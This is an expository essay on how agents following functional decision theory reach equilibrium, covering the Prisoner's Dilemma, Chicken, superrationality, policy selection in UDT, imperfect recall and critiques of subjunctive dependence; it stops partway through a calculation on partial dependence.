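# Equilibrium among agents that all follow functional decision theory

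## What is functional decision theory, and what does ordinary equilibrium analysis assume?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best consequences if the function produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. Much of the interest in FDT comes from situations where several agents reason alike, because by determining its own function's output, an agent may also determine what the others do. The Nash equilibrium, the central concept of game theory, rests on the assumption that one player's choice can change while everyone else's choices stay the same. FDT agents sometimes reject this assumption. If all the players reject it, it is no longer obvious what an equilibrium is, or whether one exists.

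### Games, payoffs and the Nash test

Formally, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of strategies. The numbers represent everything the player cares about in the outcome, so a player that maximises its payoff need not be selfish. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, the police question two robbers separately, and each robber can keep quiet (cooperate with the partner) or confess (defect). In the table below, the row player's payoff comes first.

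| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy gives a probability to each of a player's basic ("pure") strategies, for instance cooperating 40% of the time and defecting otherwise. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called a combination of mixed strategies s an equilibrium point if, for every player i,

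uᵢ(s) = max over rᵢ of uᵢ(s; rᵢ)

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, and (s; rᵢ) is the combination that results when player i switches to strategy rᵢ and the others keep theirs. The combination s is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then yields 3q on average, while defecting yields 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting yields 1 + q more, which is positive for every q. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it yields more against every strategy the other player might use, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting alone.

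An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one player without being worse for another. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three cells of the table are Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so a Pareto-optimal outcome need not be fair.

The Nash test has the advantage of generality. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, and some games have none without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive choosing which bridge to cross while a pursuer chooses where to wait. If the fugitive were sure to use a particular bridge, the pursuer would wait there. Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's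 symmetries, so that players in interchangeable positions use the same strategy. The two prisoners are in interchangeable positions, but their symmetric equilibrium is still mutual defection, because the test changes one player's strategy at a time and holds the other's fixed.

Nash described his theory as one in which each participant "acts independently, without collaboration or communication with any of the others". This assumes both that no signal passes between the players and that if one player chose differently, the others would still choose as they do. The first assumption usually makes the second seem too obvious to mention, but the second can be false even when the first is true. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players "opaque" to one another if a switch by one leaves the others' strategies unchanged. They consider this unrealistic in many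 situations.

### The FDT rule

Decision theorists disagree about the same kind of what-if. Followers of all three theories maximise expected utility, and they differ over how to imagine an action that they may not in fact take. An evidential decision theorist treats the action as a piece of news and works out how good the outcome probably is, given that news. A causal decision theorist imagines her physical act changing, along with whatever the act causes, and leaves the rest of the world as it is. An FDT agent imagines a change in the output of its decision function, along with everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as their equation (4):

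FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

A is the set of available actions, V is the agent's own utility, E is the expected value, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest expected utility. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

On the left side of the equation, FDT(P, G, x) is the action the calculation returns, while on the right it is a variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for whatever this same procedure outputs on these inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs on the right to mark the difference. The circularity is harmless because an agent can have a name for its output before it knows what the output is.

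P is a probability distribution representing the agent's beliefs about ordinary facts and, more unusually, about the outputs of mathematical functions. One variable in P might be the value of 6288 + 1048, with nearly all of its probability on 7336. Another is the output of the agent's own decision function.

G is a graph whose arrows show which variables change when another one does. For a causal decision theorist, the arrows are causal. An FDT agent's graph must also include what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. For example, if two accurate calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, compute the same sum, neither affects the other, but both displays would differ if the sum came to something else. Mere correlation isn't enough. If both calculators happen to be pink,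 the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one were green. Subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence as a special case, so a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display also depends on the sum. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, stress that implementations of the same function match even counterfactually, which FDT requires.

The last input, x, is what the agent has observed, and FDT agents use it differently from causal and evidential agents. A causal or evidential agent updates its beliefs on x and then compares actions. An FDT agent uses x to select which variable to intervene on, namely the output of its function *given x*. The transparent Newcomb problem shows the difference. An agent faces two see-through boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled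 the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If both boxes are full, causal and evidential agents take both, since they can see that the million is there. The FDT agent leaves the $1,000, because it compares what would happen if its function output "leave it" on seeing two full boxes with what would happen if it output "take it". The expected payoff is about $990,000 for the first and about $11,000 for the second, because an agent disposed to take the $1,000 would nearly always have found the second box empty.

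Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, a plan that assigns an action to every possible observation. They set it aside for simplicity, arguing that it makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents, but those are the problems that matter for a theory of equilibrium.

### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but they know they reason the same way from the same considerations.

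Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because if one twin switches to defection while the other still cooperates, the first twin's payoff rises from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000. Defecting is also better when a twin is unsure what the other will do. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, for every p. A causal decision theorist reasons this way and defects. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000.

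The agent observes nothing, so x drops out of equation (4). In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from the output of the decision function to both twins' acts. Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate, which is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which is worth $1,000, so the agent cooperates. With the smaller payoffs in the table above, the comparison would be 3 against 1.

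FDT and ordinary equilibrium analysis disagree about a single step, the substitution (s; rᵢ). The FDT agent accepts the payoff table. It wants money for itself, and V contains no term for its twin's welfare. It also agrees that its actions cannot influence the other room. But it denies that the cell with $1,001,000 describes what would happen if it defected. That cell requires one function to give two different outputs on the same input, so the agent does not consider it when deciding.

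Many game theorists will see cooperation here as a plain mistake because it is strictly dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that almost all theorists regard avoiding strictly dominated strategies as a minimum requirement of economic rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance itself depends on a counterfactual. Showing that defection dominates requires varying the agent's act while holding the twin's fixed, which they compare to imagining that a sound calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum itself remains 7336. If one varies the function's output instead, cooperation gives the better result. This seems to answer the charge of irrationality, but if every theory has its own notion of dominance, then FDT's notion is no evidence for FDT either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and base their case on how much utility the agents end up with.

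That standard doesn't settle everything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example in which two copies of a program are about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who can rewrite one copy, after the copying and before the game, should make it defect, but someone writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate. Both pieces of advice are correct for the same payoffs. The Nash test treats a player's choice like rewriting one copy, while equation (4) treats it like writing the shared program. The unresolved question is which of the two an agent's deliberation more closely resembles.

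Philosophers as a group have not accepted the FDT answer. Soares and Fallenstein describe causal decision theory as the academic standard. A philosophy journal rejected the FDT paper, and a referee who had recommended major revisions later published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, adding that he thinks the account is wrong. The *Journal of Philosophy* did publish Levinstein and Soares's version of the theory.

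### Supposing the impossible

The "do" in equation (4) raises a deeper difficulty. A decision function is a mathematical object, so if it outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it could no more output "defect" on that input than 6288 + 1048 could equal anything but 7336. Yet the agent has to compare the two outputs, at least one of which is impossible. Philosophers call the supposition of something impossible a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of how to reason from one.

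The agent can't avoid the impossible supposition by asking "what if I used a different function?", an alternative that Yudkowsky and Soares consider. Using a different function is possible, but anyone who predicts the agent is predicting the function it really uses. To keep the predictions in line with the act, the agent must still imagine its predictors responding as if the real function behaved like the substitute, which is impossible. Ordinary conditional probability also fails, because no one had a formal definition that works when the condition is a false statement of logic.

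So Yudkowsky and Soares take G as given. The agent starts its calculation from this graph, which shows how a change in the function's output would affect everything else. Causal decision theorists also start from a graph, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. In 2017 there was no such method for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares called finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. That is some evidence that the task is possible, though it doesn't settle which arrows belong in the graph.

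The gap is serious for games because the arrows determine the result. In the twin dilemma, the arrows follow from the description of the problem. If the payoffs stay the same but the agent's function has an arrow only to the agent's own act, equation (4) gives defection, as causal decision theory does. Knowing that both players follow FDT is therefore not enough to determine how they play, unless one can also establish that their choices depend on the same function.

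### What could replace the Nash test?

Even given the graph, we still need a definition of equilibrium. In the twin dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but an FDT agent would move away from it and would stay at mutual cooperation. So we can't define equilibrium for FDT agents by picking the best Nash equilibrium.

Deleting the assumption that the others stay fixed is not enough either. Halpern and Pass tried something close to this. In their motivating example, two firms each consider suing the other, and each thinks its plans may leak. If a leak has probability ε and would provoke a countersuit, a firm does better to hold back whenever ε times the cost of being sued exceeds the gain from suing. A leak is a causal channel, which the twins lack, but the formal framework is broader than the example. It lets players hold any belief about how others would respond to a switch,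 so it rules out very little. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their conditions for equilibrium allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, since each outcome gives both players at least the 1 they could guarantee themselves by defecting.

The outcome therefore depends on what replaces the assumption. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) surveys several proposals from this "non-Nashian" line of work. In the proposal where players are fully transparent to each other, the outcome sometimes coincides with a Nash equilibrium, sometimes improves on it for everyone, and sometimes leaves some players better off and others worse off. Dropping the assumption also removes Nash's guarantee that an equilibrium exists, because his proof adds up what each player could gain by switching alone. If every player chooses by equation (4), and every player knows that the others do, what condition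 must their choices meet to count as an equilibrium?

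## What do identical FDT agents play against one another?

The answer from Equation (4) is clearest when exact copies play a symmetric game, where the players have the same options and swapping positions only swaps their payoffs. Suppose all the players run the same decision function with the same beliefs and observations, and they all know this. Then, as in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, setting the shared function's output to a strategy σ makes everyone play σ.

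Write u(r, σ) for what one player gets by playing r while the others all play σ. In a symmetric game, the Nash test for everyone playing σ is

u(σ, σ) ≥ u(r, σ) for every strategy r

Copies following equation (4) ignore u(r, σ) for any r different from σ and choose

σ* = argmax over σ of u(σ, σ)

This σ* is the symmetric optimum, the strategy that is best for each player given that all players use the same one.

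### Hofstadter's superrationality

The rule is older than FDT. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted a *Scientific American* column from June 1983 in which he argued that ideal reasoners would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He wrote that if the answer can be found by reasoning, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either all rational players cooperate or all defect, and each of them prefers that all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so. He also found that randomising would not help them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who both cooperate with probability p expect 1 + 3p − p² each, which increases with p up to p = 1.

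Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice to play against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have paid each player $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. The result disappointed Hofstadter, but it is weak evidence against the argument, because his friends weren't copies of one another and some of them said their choice had no bearing on anyone else's. Hofstadter agreed that a player who believes this should defect.

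In the Alignment Forum's entry on superrationality, Demski describes the principle as reasoning as if you controlled the other player's policy in symmetric games. FDT copies reason the same way, but from a different premise. Hofstadter's argument works only if reason singles out one answer, which any rational being would then find. FDT copies would choose the same answer even if reason allowed more than one, because they run the same function. This premise is safer, but it applies to far fewer pairs of players.

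In some games, identical FDT agents do best by randomising. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't communicate. Anyone may send a telegram, and the sender gets the money only if nobody else sends one. Nobody wins if all twenty send one or if none do. If each sends with probability p, a given player wins with probability p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is highest at p = 1/20. Each player then has a chance of just under 2%, and the chance that somebody wins is about 38%.

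One objection is that a player who rolls "don't send" has nothing to lose by sending anyway. Hofstadter replied that someone who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. FDT makes this reply more exact. All twenty copies run the same function, so if it outputs "send" after a bad roll, they all send whatever they roll, and nobody wins the prize. A copy that updated on its bad roll would be indifferent, since it wins nothing either way. An FDT agent doesn't update, so it still compares a 2% chance of winning if the copies follow the die with zero if they don't, and it doesn't send.

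The dice have to be independent, however. Copies that draw pseudorandom numbers from the same seed would all send or all stay silent.

### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are made up for illustration.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

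If both copies swerve with probability s, each expects

6s² + 2s(1 − s) + 7s(1 − s) = 9s − 3s²

The slope, 9 − 6s, is positive for every s between 0 and 1, so the maximum is at s = 1, where both copies swerve and get 6 each.

This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who knows that the other will swerve gets 7 by going straight. The game has two Nash equilibria without randomising, and in both, one driver swerves while the other goes straight. In its only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each driver randomises. Against a driver who swerves with probability s, swerving yields an average of 2 + 4s and going straight yields 7s. These are equal at s = 2/3, where each driver gets 14/3, or about 4.67. Copies do better, since both swerve and get 6. But no threat or penalty keeps them swerving, and an opponent that predicted a copy's choice without sharing its function could go straight and get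 7, leaving the copy with 2.

### Labels, and choosing whole policies

In another game, each player gets 1 if the two act differently and nothing if they act alike. If both copies choose act A with probability a and act B otherwise, they differ with probability 2a(1 − a). This is highest at a = 1/2, where each copy's expected payoff is 1/2. Copies that can't randomise get nothing. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar game, which they regard as unfair to FDT. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does, so the FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win.

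Suppose one copy sees the word "first" before acting and the other sees "second". The words don't affect the payoffs, but they give the function two different inputs, so it can return different outputs. If the policy is "A on seeing *first*, B on seeing *second*", each copy gets 1 for certain.

Whether the copies find this policy depends on what they optimise. Equation (4) intervenes on the output for one observation and takes the output for the other from the agent's existing beliefs. The same issue came up for updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that evaluates choices from the agent's prior beliefs, before any observation. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* distinguishes two versions. UDT 1.0 takes the action with the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent's code outputs that action on the present observation. UDT 1.1 first finds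 the best overall policy and then does what it prescribes for the present observation.

In the labels game, a UDT 1.0 agent that sees "first" must assign a probability q to its code outputting A on "second". Choosing A is then worth 1 − q and choosing B is worth q. If q is 1/2, an agent that breaks ties alphabetically picks A. The copy that sees "second" goes through the same steps and also picks A, so both get nothing. Some other prior beliefs would have led the copies to choose different acts, but UDT 1.0 has no step that supplies such beliefs.

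A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies. The two that give the same act on both labels are worth 0, and the two that give different acts are worth 1. The alphabetical rule again breaks the tie, this time in favour of "A on *first*, B on *second*". The tie does no harm here because each copy chooses its policy before using its own label, so both choose the same one.

UDT 1.0 can also fail when the copies need to act alike. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter whose partner hunts hares should hunt hares too. A copy that sees "first" and expects its code to output "hare" on "second" will therefore choose "hare", and the copy that sees "second" will do the same if it expects "hare" on "first". Each choice is the best response to the other, so both copies hunt hares. UDT 1.1 instead compares "stag on both" with "hare on both", so the agent "can hunt stag with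 itself", as *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* puts it.

Such failures show why choosing whole policies can matter in problems with several agents, as Yudkowsky and Soares noted. But a single agent could also face the labels problem, if a predictor offered it a prize on the condition that it would act differently on heads and on tails. Choosing whole policies seems to matter when the payoff depends jointly on outputs for more than one observation, however many agents there are. Such payoffs are common when copies are in different positions.

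Labels don't always help. If one Chicken player were randomly labeled "first" and the other "second", the policy "straight on *first*, swerve on *second*" would give each player a payoff of 7 or 2, an average of 4.5. Copies would ignore the labels and both swerve, because that gives each a higher average payoff.

### When the symmetric optimum is also a Nash equilibrium

Copies don't play a Nash equilibrium in Chicken, but they do in the labels game. When both players toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, each has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever it does, so neither gains by deviating. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved a general result for common-payoff games, in which all players always receive the same payoff. If small symmetric changes can't improve a symmetric strategy in such a game,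 then it is a Nash equilibrium, so no single player can gain by changing its own strategy, however large the change.

To prove this, suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and that every player instead shifts a tiny probability ε towards it. The chance that this changes exactly one player's action is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that it changes two or more is of the order of ε², which is far smaller for small ε. When exactly one action changes, the team gains on average, by assumption. So for small enough ε the shared shift improves the team's result, which means the original strategy wasn't a symmetric optimum.

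Chicken shows why the payoffs must be common. If both copies start out always swerving and then become slightly more likely to go straight, each gains 1 when it alone goes straight (7 instead of 6) and loses 4 when only the other does (2 instead of 6). Each copy's expected payoff therefore falls by 3 per unit of probability, which matches the slope of 9s − 3s² at s = 1. The Nash test includes only the gain of 1. With common payoffs, a change by the other player affects me exactly as it affects her, so the two effects can't have opposite signs.

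The theorem is fairly robust. If the payoffs are equal only to within ε, or the strategy is within ε of a symmetric optimum, no player can gain more than a fixed multiple of ε by deviating, though the multiple depends on the game. The converse is false, because a symmetric Nash equilibrium need not be a symmetric optimum. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis that each choose between two groups of passengers, where either group needs both taxis. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, neither can gain by deviating, so this is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, even though it is the worst symmetric strategy. Copies would never choose it, since they would do better by both always going to the same group.

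A symmetric optimum can also be fragile when more than one player changes strategy. Emmons and colleagues show that in games with common payoffs, apart from certain degenerate ones, a symmetric optimum that involves randomising can be improved by some small joint change that treats the players differently. In the labels game, if one player leans slightly towards A, the other should always choose B. Emmons and colleagues also ran optimisation algorithms on games with random payoffs, two to five players and two to five actions. In 36% to 60% of these games, depending on the size, the best symmetric strategy they found was randomised. Wherever the optimum is fragile in this way, exact copies would gain from a label that told them apart.

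### Copies as one forgetful player

Game theorists have studied much the same problem as imperfect recall. A player with imperfect recall forgets things it once knew, and may face the same situation several times without being able to tell the occasions apart. In the absentminded driver problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein posed in 1997, a driver can't remember how many junctions she has passed. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which she gets 6 if she continues at two junctions and exits at the third, and nothing otherwise. If she continues with probability c each time, her expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c). Always continuing and always exiting both yield nothing. Her best choice is c = 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 8/9. Three copies that share the payoff and don't know which junction they are at face the same maximisation problem.

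Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that users may run an agent with the same source code in many places, and that one can treat all the instances as a single forgetful agent. They compare three standards for this agent's strategy, which correspond well to the theories discussed here.

- *Ex-ante optimality* asks for the best strategy as judged before the game begins. UDT 1.1 and the policy version of FDT aim at this.
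- *The evidential equilibrium* asks whether the agent could gain by changing what it does in one kind of situation, every time that situation occurs, while its behaviour in all other situations stays fixed. This is close to UDT 1.0 and to equation (4).
- *The causal equilibrium* asks about a change on one occasion only, with everything else fixed, including what the agent does on other occasions that look the same. This is the Nash test applied to a single agent's separate decisions.

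An ex-ante optimal strategy is also an equilibrium in both senses, but an equilibrium in either sense can earn less than the optimum. In the labels game, for example, tossing a fair coin on both labels is an equilibrium in both senses but earns only 1/2.

These results may not carry over to selfish copies. A single forgetful player's instances share one payoff, so they form a team, and the player's optimum is an equilibrium. In Chicken, each driver wants their own payoff. If both cared about the average instead, mutual swerving would give each of them 6, a mismatch 4.5 and a crash 0, so swerving would be the best reply to anything the other did. Copies swerve whether or not they share goals, but mutual swerving is a Nash equilibrium only if they do.

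A best shared strategy always exists, because its expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities and the set of strategies is closed and bounded. The maximum payoff is also unique. Copies therefore regain the guarantee of existence that is lost when one drops Nash's assumption, though finding the maximum can be very hard. Tewolde and colleagues show in the 2023 paper that deciding whether a forgetful player can reach a given payoff is NP-hard, even when she has only one kind of situation to plan for.

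The guarantee also fails when copies face an outside opponent. In a penalty shoot-out that Tewolde and colleagues describe in the 2024 paper, the shooter picks a direction twice, forgets the first choice before making the second, and scores only if the two match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because neither side could favour a direction in equilibrium, yet a shooter who tosses a fresh coin each time would do better by always shooting left. An equilibrium does exist if the shooter can use the same coin toss for both decisions, so the source of randomness is again part of the problem.

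### When ties remain

The best value is unique, but more than one strategy may reach it. For two copies with two options, it is easy to say when. Let a and d be the payoffs when both take the first option and when both take the second, and let b and c be the two payoffs when they differ. If each copy takes the first option with probability p, it expects

ap² + (b + c)p(1 − p) + d(1 − p)²

If b + c is greater than a + d, this curve bends downwards and has a single highest point, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the labels game. Otherwise the highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1, and it is unique unless a equals d. So ties arise only when the two uniform choices give the same payoff and mismatches give no more on average, as when two drivers must keep to the same side of the road and neither side is better.

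So having several Nash equilibria is not an obstacle in itself. In a game that a friend of Hofstadter's devised, twenty people each have a button. Pushing it pays $100 for certain, and not pushing pays $1,000 if nobody pushes and nothing otherwise. Everyone pushing and nobody pushing are both Nash equilibria. Hofstadter worried that a slight doubt about the others would make everyone doubt more, until all twenty pushed. If the players are exact copies, their unique symmetric optimum is not to push. Even if each of the other nineteen might push by accident, a copy would do best not to push as long as each one's chance of doing so was below about 11%.

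If a real tie remains, "argmax" in equation (4) picks out several actions, and an agent needs a further rule to choose among them. Exact copies share that rule, so if it is deterministic, they end up on the same side of the road. If the rule is to toss a coin, they collide half the time, even though both sides were optimal. Two FDT agents that break ties differently can again fail to coordinate in the labels game. One may choose "A on *first*, B on *second*" and the other the reverse, so they both play A or both play B and get nothing.

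## When does one FDT agent's choice depend on another's?

Two agents can both follow FDT exactly without being copies of each other. They may differ in what they believe, want or have seen, and then it is unclear whether either one's choice depends on the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this dependence determines whether they cooperate.

### One theory, different inputs

In equation (4), FDT is a function of the agent's beliefs P, its graph G and its observations x. P also captures the agent's goals, because it includes a variable V for the agent's own utility. Agents that follow FDT with different inputs are like calculators computing different sums. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, contrary to arithmetic, it would be unclear what a calculator adding 6288 and 1049 would show.

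Yudkowsky and Soares keep FDT's outputs separate in two problems where the function might run on different inputs. One is the smoking lesion problem, a hypothetical case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Agents with the lesion have a different utility function from agents without it, and neither kind can tell which utility function it has. The graph has one variable for FDT's output with the first utility function and another for its output with the second. Supposing that the first output is "smoke" doesn't change the probability of the second. In the transparent Newcomb problem, they likewise separate FDT's output on seeing a full box from its output on seeing an empty one.

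This is only weak evidence about games. The second output doesn't affect the right choice in either problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares had no reason to connect it to the first. But if we also leave the outputs of two FDT players with different goals or beliefs unconnected, each player holds the other's output fixed while it deliberates, and both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. We could add an arrow to the graph so that the two outputs vary together. FDT permits this but doesn't specify when to do it or how strong the connection should be.

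On a literal reading, even a trivial difference breaks the link between two agents' choices. Two copies in rooms with different colored wallpaper, for example, have different x. If the agents choose whole policies, as in the labels game, a difference in x no longer breaks the link, but agents with a different P or G may still choose different policies.

An FDT agent can't choose FDT's output for agents whose goals differ from its own. Suppose Row wants money for Row, Column wants money for Column, and each picks a plan that covers both of them. Row's favourite plan is that agents with Row's goal defect while agents with Column's goal cooperate, which pays Row 5. Column's favourite is the reverse. Each carries out its part of the plan it picked, so both defect and get 1.

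Even selfish twins may not share an input, depending on how one writes down their preferences. If each wants "money for me", they have the same goal. If one wants money for Alice and the other wants money for Beth, their goals differ, although they would behave just as selfishly. A commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that UDT allows only the second kind of goal, because its utility functions rank whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

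### Ten voters

Near the end of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who each decide whether to spend $1,000 on getting to a voting booth. Each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote, and nothing otherwise. They argue that if it is common knowledge that everyone follows causal decision theory, nobody will vote unless already convinced that the other nine will. In a group of FDT agents, each agent votes because she sees that the others will "reason symmetrically".

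We know only that the members of this group follow FDT, which isn't enough to justify symmetric reasoning. If one voter suspects that another has misread the rules, and the others don't share her suspicion, her P differs from theirs and she is evaluating the FDT function on a different input. The conclusion may still be right, but it needs a further premise, either that the ten voters have the same inputs or that their outputs change together even though their inputs differ.

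The example is also an odd choice for showing the benefits of dependence, because everyone voting is already a Nash equilibrium. When all ten vote, each gets $999,000, and anyone who stayed at home would get nothing. Nobody voting is also an equilibrium, since a lone voter loses $1,000. But a causal decision theorist votes if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other nine will all vote. If she thinks they decide independently, a 47% chance of each one voting is enough.

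Dependence between the agents' choices could help the group here reach the better of two equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would have to keep the players at an outcome that each could improve on by deviating alone, which is harder.

The voters don't have to be perfect copies either. Suppose a voter thinks each of the other nine would match her choice with probability p, independently of the rest, and would otherwise stay at home. Voting is then worthwhile if p⁹ is greater than 0.001, so p must again be above about 46%. With a hundred voters and the same stakes, p would have to be above 93%, so weak dependence quickly stops being enough to justify voting as the group grows.

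Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the idea to one agent's choices over time. The agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. She goes today because her decision next week is similar and has "no relevant differences". But by next week she will have made different observations, and in equation (4) different observations mean a different variable. Both examples rely on a looser kind of dependence than the graphs for the smoking lesion and the transparent boxes contain, and most real groups would need this looser kind.

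### Is there a fact about which function an agent computes?

So far this section has assumed that each agent has one definite decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there is no objective fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator doesn't. If the sign means the same thing on both, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, so the two compute different functions. If the sign marks positive numbers on the foreign calculator, the two compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which function the foreign calculator computes, beyond the physical facts and the interpretation we choose.

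He adds that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process runs very many algorithms at once, because many mappings from its physical states to computational states fit it. Part of the US economy might happen to run FDT's algorithm under one of these mappings. An agent supposing that its algorithm gave a different output would then have to suppose that the economy was different too.

In a game, this would mean that the same opponent is a twin under one interpretation, so cooperating is right, and a stranger under another, so defecting is right.

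Another LessWrong commenter suggests that the two agents' decision processes need only be isomorphic, meaning that their parts correspond one to one. If an agent outputs "two-box" and its French simulation outputs "deux boîtes", the difference in wording doesn't matter. Differences in weight or power consumption don't matter either, unless the payoffs depend on them. This answer seems right but incomplete. It is easier to apply in games, because the payoff table determines which acts count as cooperating, whatever the players call them.

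Isomorphism deals only with notation, though. A machine that always cooperates gives the same output in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a cooperating FDT agent, but it would cooperate whatever the agent decided. To distinguish the machine from a twin of the agent, we have to know what the machine would do if the agent's function had a different output, which is the question we started with. Isomorphism also doesn't help with players who are merely similar, and MacAskill expects his objection to apply to them too.

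Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, replies that he needs facts about computation for other purposes too. For example, it seems to him that whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes. He agrees that a good account shouldn't imply that nearly everything computes nearly everything, and considers this problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He also suggests that the counterfactuals might be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian, but concedes that "greater indeterminacy is still worse". He first argued that causal decision theory faces the same problem because "physics is math", but dropped this argument after another commenter pointed out that physical systems have well-defined causal counterfactuals.

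Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote that they talk about a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that one could instead say that the decision-makers depend on each other. The second wording doesn't require a fact about functions, but it leaves the dependence unexplained. Schwarz, the philosopher who published his referee's report on the FDT paper, asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible, unlike FDT's own supposition. In a game, however, the agent would still have to work out whether the other players are of that kind.

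The subjective reading works better for a lone agent than for players in a game. Suppose Row's graph has an arrow from Row's decision function to Column's choice, but Column's graph has no arrow from Column's decision function to Row's choice. Row cooperates, Column defects, and Row gets nothing. The graph G is one of FDT's inputs, so the two agents give the function different inputs. By the strict test, Column is right to leave the arrow out. An FDT agent that wants to cooperate therefore needs some reason to think that its opponent draws the graph the same way.

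### Partial dependence

MacAskill has a related objection, that a tiny physical change could implausibly reverse FDT's recommendation. In a series of physical processes, each slightly more like a predictor than the last, FDT must at some point switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one. Demski replies that every rule for picking the best option behaves this way, since a tiny change in the numbers can put a different option ahead.

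This reply works only if dependence can come in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, holding that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without removing it. In Demski's example, a predictor knows only that the agent is Scottish. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that is connected with why this agent takes both boxes. If the agent took one box, those 10% might do the same, while the other 90% would choose as before.

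A simple illustration shows what partial dependence does to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the other player copies my actual choice with probability p, and otherwise cooperates with probability q whatever I do. My expected payoffs are

Cooperate: 3p + 3q(1 − p)

Defect: p + (1 + 4q)(1 − p)

Cooperating is better when

p > (1 + q)/(3 + q)

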